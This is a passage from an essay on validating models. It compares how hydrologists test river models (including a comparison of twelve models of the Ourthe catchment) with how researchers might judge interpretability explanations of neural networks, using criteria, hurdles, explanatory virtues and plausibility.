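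The reply is fair if the researcher stated that scope before the test. If a label covers only English text, it is not contradicted when the unit ignores French contracts. But if the researcher adds the restriction after seeing the results, it is a new explanation, and the researcher cannot test it on the passages that prompted it. Oreskes and colleagues criticised modellers who made this mistake by adjusting their parameters to fit the data they had set aside for testing. The researcher would need to test the new explanation under new conditions within the narrower scope, such as on traditional contracts from another country or century.

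Refsgaard applies the same discipline to river models. A model is valid only for the outputs and conditions that modellers have tested. A model that predicts flow well at a catchment's outlet often does much worse at points inside the catchment, and its success with flow does not show that it can predict soil erosion on a hillside. Modellers therefore have a reason not to define a model's scope too broadly.

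A label's scope can also be too narrow. A label that covers only traditional English contracts is easy to defend, but it is no use to someone who wants to know how the model will handle a tenancy agreement in plain language. The person who will rely on an explanation should therefore help decide its scope. If they need it for conditions that nobody can test in advance, Refsgaard's advice on predicting how nuclear waste will spread over thousands of years applies. Such predictions can still be useful, but modellers should treat them as more uncertain than usual and should not call the model validated.

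## Checking several criteria at once

Klemeš's tests change the conditions under which a model has to predict flow, but hydrologists usually still compare only flow with reality. Models A and B give identical flow until a store overflows, so hydrologists could not tell them apart even with fifty years of ordinary records. Improving the fit would not help either, since any adjustment that improves A's flow has an equivalent in B. But one rough measurement of the upper store would be enough to distinguish them. A second kind of evidence can rule out a model that passes every test based on the first, as long as the rival models predict different results for it.

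Tracers, which are substances that travel with the water, such as chloride or a heavy isotope of oxygen, can provide such evidence. A flow record shows how quickly a river responds to rain, whereas a tracer shows how long the water itself takes to reach the river. These times can be very different, because new rain often pushes out water that was already in the ground. Hydrologists have used tracers to find that much of the water in many floods fell well before the storm.

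Suppose model A's lower store also holds 900 mm of water below the level at which it drains. This extra water doesn't change the flow, but a tracer mixes with all the water in the store. Under steady rain of 5 mm a day, the store holds 1,000 mm instead of 100 mm, so the average stay rises from 100/5, or 20 days, to 1,000/5, or 200 days. A tracer in the rain would reveal the extra water, but it would not distinguish the original A from B if water mixes fully within each store, because the tracer would go through the same two delays in both models, in the opposite order.

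### Twelve models of one river

Bouaziz, Fenicia and colleagues (2021), in *Behind the scenes of streamflow model performance*, compared the insides of 12 models that eight research groups had calibrated on the flow of the Ourthe, a tributary of the Meuse in Belgium. The groups had used the same weather data and the same measures of fit. In the years after the calibration period, all 12 models had median NSE scores above 0.7, and their typical annual flow was within 6% of the measured flow. Bouaziz and colleagues tested the hypothesis that such models also represent the catchment in similar ways, and found large differences. (They studied snow in a smaller catchment within the same basin.)

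| Quantity | Range across the models | Satellite-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total evaporation | 507–707 mm a year | 578 mm |
| Rain that evaporates from leaves (4 models) | 100–340 mm a year | 189 mm |
| Days with snow in store (7 models) | about 28–90 a year | – |
| Largest amount of snow in a typical year (7 models) | 3–15 mm of water | – |
| Water that the root zone can hold (10 models) | 74–277 mm | – |
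| Difference between highest and lowest total storage | 200–280 mm | – |

A model called VHM, whose calibration had skipped a step meant to balance the water, gave the highest total evaporation. Its evaporation and river flow together exceeded the rainfall by roughly 160 mm a year, but this excess did not show in its flow score. The other 11 models agreed closely on total evaporation, which the rain and flow data largely determine, but not on how much of it came from leaves.

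M5 was among the best models at simulating river flow, but its root zone, the layer of soil that plants take water from, ran dry for days every summer. In September 2016, its evaporation fell almost to zero for as long as nine days at a time. About half of the catchment is forest, and neither the evaporation estimate nor satellite images of the vegetation showed such a drop. Another model, GR4H, kept its root zone about a quarter full, which was enough to supply its plants. Both models' flows stayed close to the measurements. M5's did so because it still had water in a slower store that fed the river.

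Correlations with soil moisture would not have exposed the problem, because they ranged only from 0.88 to 0.90. The range was narrow partly because Bouaziz and colleagues smoothed the satellite data over whatever period suited each model best, from 15 to 60 days. The nonsense model of British rivers had matched soil moisture almost as easily.

Bouaziz and colleagues then ranked the models on eight criteria. NAM, wflow_hbv and PRESAGES did best, with median ranks of 2 to 3. But NAM simulated stored snow on about 90 days a year, compared with the 28 to 62 that Bouaziz and colleagues expected, and its evaporation from leaves was 80% above the satellite-based estimate, more than the 50% they allowed. A model can thus have a good median rank despite failing on individual criteria. PRESAGES has no snow store and does not calculate evaporation from leaves separately, so it had no rank on those two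 criteria. A model may therefore rank well partly because it omits processes it could have simulated badly.

They did not reject any of the models, because the satellite data are uncertain too. The satellite estimate of evaporation from leaves, for example, is about 50% lower than other estimates. This caution is reasonable for any single criterion, but it leaves a water manager with 12 models that cannot all be right.

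### Limits set before the model runs

A stricter approach is to reject any model that falls outside Beven's limits of acceptability, which modellers set in advance from the likely errors in each observation. These errors can be large, as he explains in *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes* (Beven, 2012). For example, hydrologists usually measure a river's height and convert it into flow using a curve fitted to a few direct measurements, and they can make few of these during floods.

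Bouaziz and colleagues cite a study of 43 British catchments that estimated the typical uncertainty at 12% for average flows, 24% for high flows and 34% for low flows. If the recorded flow is 100, the limits would be 88 and 112 for an average flow and 76 and 124 for a high one, so a simulated flow of 120 would be acceptable for a high flow but not for an average one.

The limits also have to allow for faulty rainfall data, which are hard to recognise. According to Beven, often the only sign is that a model fails after a particular storm but works at other times, and the model could equally be at fault. Setting the limits in advance does not solve this problem, but it stops modellers from widening them afterwards to save a model they favour.

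If Bouaziz and colleagues had treated four of their criteria as limits, they would have rejected eight of the 12 models. One model would have failed on total evaporation, two on evaporation from leaves, three on snow and five on a dry root zone, with three models failing two criteria. Of the four remaining models, only wflow_hbv has all the parts that these criteria test. But the plausible range for snow came partly from the models' own results, so it was not a limit set in advance.

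### Explanatory virtues

Two explanations of a network can also pass the same kind of test and still be incompatible. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two published accounts of how the same network performs the same mathematical task. Both seemed valid, but they contradicted each other. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of perfect explanations for one tiny network. They mention a possible remedy, the "inner interpretability" framework of Vilas and others, which requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria.

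Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging explanations of a network's mechanism in two stages. An explanation must first meet four conditions: it concerns the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, gives a continuous chain of causes and makes testable predictions. Researchers then compare the explanations that qualify by their explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

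Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four methods: clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs. Clustering sorts inputs into groups and describes a typical member of each. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. For a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99, running all 10,000 cases would prove its accuracy. A good explanation should make it possible to prove nearly as high an accuracy with far less computation.

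| Virtue | What it requires | How current methods do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A good fit to the data behind the explanation | Most methods aim for it |
| Precision | Predictions that rule out many possible results | Compact proofs reward it |
| Unification | One account of observations that seem unrelated | Poor for circuits, which researchers usually study one task at a time |
| Simplicity | A short explanation | Autoencoders usually count active units; compact proofs measure computation |
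| Fruitfulness | Correct predictions about new data | Autoencoders are open to such tests; clustering may fail on unusual inputs |
| Falsifiability | Some possible result that would refute it | Good for all four |
| Being hard to vary | No small change that would do as well or better | Doubtful for autoencoders, since some units barely affect the output |
| Lawfulness | A basis in general laws about networks | Poor for clustering, autoencoders and circuits |

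These marks show what each method takes into account. They do not show whether a particular explanation is right, because a method that aims for accuracy can still produce an inaccurate explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. To illustrate the last, they use the Greek myth that winter comes when Persephone visits the underworld and her mother grieves. The myth predicts one winter a year, but other gods could replace these two without changing the prediction. By contrast, every detail of the modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, affects what it predicts. They define an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit increases

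log(accuracy) − complexity

An extra clause must therefore improve the fit by more than it adds to the complexity.

Plausibility is not one of the virtues, but the closest to it is the prior, which is the probability of an explanation given background theory. For an explanation of a network that detects pneumonia, that background should include how networks learn and what was in the training images, as well as what doctors know about lungs.

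### Hurdles or averages

A complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input meets seven of the 14 criteria in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's rubric, including accuracy and falsifiability. They still don't consider it a good explanation, mainly because it simplifies nothing. Counting the criteria an explanation meets is therefore not enough, and researchers have to decide which failures it can make up for by meeting other criteria.

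Suppose a network detects pneumonia from haze in the lungs but needs less haze when the image carries Hospital A's label. One explanation mentions only the haze, and another mentions both the haze and the label. Researchers score each explanation out of 100 on four criteria. The random-network control score is the percentage of random networks that the explanation fits less well than it fits the trained one. The intervention score is the percentage of the explanation's predictions that are correct when researchers add or remove the label. The new-hospital score is the same percentage for images from a new hospital that carry no label. The simplicity score is 100 for an explanation with one clue and 50 for an explanation with two.

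| Explanation | Random-network control | Intervention | New regime | Simplicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze only | 100 | 40 | 90 | 100 | 82.5 |
| Haze and label | 95 | 85 | 90 | 50 | 80 |

The haze-only explanation has the higher average, and a radiologist would probably find it more plausible. But if each explanation must score at least 80 on the first three criteria, only the one with both clues passes. If the minimum applied to simplicity too, neither would pass. The average depends just as much on the researchers' choices, because halving the weight of simplicity changes the scores to 80 and 84, which reverses the order.

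Hurdles suit this case better because the haze-only explanation implies that the label has no effect, and the interventions show that it does. Simplicity cannot make up for that error, and is better used to choose between explanations that have passed the other tests.

Requiring an explanation to pass every test can also eliminate good explanations. If a faithful explanation has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 66% chance of passing all four. An unfaithful one with a 40% chance on each test would pass all four less than 3% of the time. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident in an explanation that passes. If one narrowly fails a test, they should repeat the test before rejecting it, which is easy to do with a network.

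### Problems with combining criteria

Criteria can conflict even when they use the same data. In the Meuse comparison, satellites detected snow on 92% of the days when wflow_hbv and two other models simulated it, but these models missed about 62% of the snowy days. NAM, M4 and M5 missed 29%, but about 32% of the snowy days they simulated were false alarms. Similarly, there may be no circuit that reproduces a behaviour, contains everything relevant to it and contains nothing else. Researchers can discard any explanation that another one equals or beats on every criterion. The choice among the rest depends on the purpose. For example, someone worried about floods from melting snow might prefer false alarms to missed snow.

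Extra criteria add little if they tend to be wrong about the same explanations. Suppose 80% of faithful explanations and 20% of unfaithful ones pass a test. Passing it raises the probability that an explanation is faithful from 0.30 to 0.63. Passing a second, independent test of the same strength raises it to 0.87, but if the second test always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 0.63. Beven recommends looking for critical experiments, in which the competing models predict different results. For networks, researchers can also check whether a new test detects wrong explanations that existing tests miss.

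People can also optimize for any fixed set of criteria. Bouaziz and colleagues encourage hydrologists to calibrate models on satellite data as well as flow. This may well improve the models, but the data used for calibration can no longer independently test them. Interpretability methods that search for successful interventions have the same weakness, since the interventions can succeed through pathways the network does not normally use. The best protection is to hold back one kind of evidence until the explanation is final, and to hold back a different kind for the next explanation.

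Finally, simplicity may not be enough to choose between the remaining explanations. Models A and B, for example, have the same number of stores and parameters. Different measures of simplicity can also disagree. Suppose one autoencoder describes a passage with three active units out of a million, and another with four out of a thousand. The first uses fewer units, but identifying them takes about 60 bits (3 × log₂ 1,000,000), compared with about 40 bits (4 × log₂ 1,000) for the second.

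Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to count bits, partly because counting active units gives researchers no reason to stop enlarging the autoencoder. This is a good reason to count bits for autoencoders, but it does not establish one measure for every kind of explanation. If explanations remain tied, researchers should report the tie.

### What plausibility can still do

Plausibility helps researchers choose which explanations to test first. Doctors know that haze can be a sign of pneumonia, so it makes sense to test whether a network uses it. But researchers should also test at least one explanation that a doctor would find absurd, such as that the network uses the hospital's label.

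An implausible explanation can also be a useful warning. Pinto and Paquette give the example of a model that predicts a student is disengaged because the student did well on a problem. If that explanation is faithful, the model may have learned from noise in its training data. An odd explanation can also mean that the explanation method has failed, or that the reader doesn't know something the network has learned. All three possibilities are worth investigating. In the Meuse comparison, it seemed unlikely that evaporation from a half-forested catchment would almost stop for days, and the satellite data supported that suspicion.

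Plausibility often makes an explanation easier to understand, but it isn't necessary for understanding, as the captioned flower in the bee classifier showed. Pinto and Paquette, who believe it is, have designed a better way to measure understanding. Their network detects students who exploit an educational program's hints and feedback instead of learning. Participants see the patterns the network looks for and a record of a student's actions. They then predict the network's answer and choose which change to the record would reverse it.

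The grids label the features of each action only as v01 to v24, so participants can answer correctly without knowing whether the patterns make sense. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that someone could succeed without understanding the model's purpose. That person would still understand how the network gets from its input to its answer, which is what the explanation is supposed to convey.

The most ambitious use is as a signal to users. Jin and colleagues propose judging an explanation method by how closely the plausibility of its explanations tracks something users need to know, such as whether the network's answer is correct. Their simple model of a person working with a network shows how closely it has to track correctness. If a person who is right 80% of the time accepts a share r of the correct answers from a network that is right 90% of the time, and a share w of its wrong ones, the pair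 beats the network only if

r > 0.56 + 0.44w

Someone who accepts 40% of the wrong answers must therefore accept more than 73% of the correct ones. None of the four methods in Kim and colleagues' bird experiment would meet this condition. BagNet came closest. People accepted 57.6% of its wrong answers, so they would have had to accept over 81% of its correct ones, but they accepted 75.6%.

Designers should also compare plausibility with simpler signals. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the network's confidence indicated its errors better than the maps' concentration on the chest did. Plausibility might be more useful for other purposes, such as detecting bias, but the evidence is mixed. Jin and colleagues cite a study in which only two of six methods did well at revealing a known misleading clue in X-rays used to detect an enlarged heart.

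### Whether plausibility should count towards faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality should not be used to evaluate its faithfulness. They say people cannot judge faithfulness because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with answers that people have labelled as correct, since a method should explain a network's mistakes as well as its successes. Such labels favour explanations of what the network should have done.

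The argument about mistakes is convincing, but the one about understanding goes too far. An engineer who has seen a network's answer change when the hospital's label disappears can reject an explanation that omits the label, even without understanding the rest of the network. But the engineer is relying on evidence about the network, not on how reasonable the explanation sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule also allows experiments with people. They describe a test in which people try to predict a model's output from its explanation. It measures whether the predictions are right, not whether people find the explanation convincing.

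A Bayesian could object that plausibility affects the prior, so ignoring it discards information. How much this matters depends on how well the other tests separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Suppose one reader finds an explanation plausible and gives it a 0.30 probability of being faithful, while another finds it odd and gives it 0.10. It then passes four independent tests, each of which 90% of faithful explanations and 40% of unfaithful ones would pass. The readers' probabilities rise to 0.92 and 0.74. If only 20% of unfaithful explanations would pass each test, the probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.98, so the initial disagreement makes little difference.

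When the tests are weak, the prior matters more, but that is no reason to include it in the faithfulness score. The two readers have different background knowledge, and both would find a score harder to use if it included the researcher's opinion. They might also count plausibility twice, once in the score and again in their own judgement. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the test results separately and saying how plausible they found the explanation beforehand, and why.
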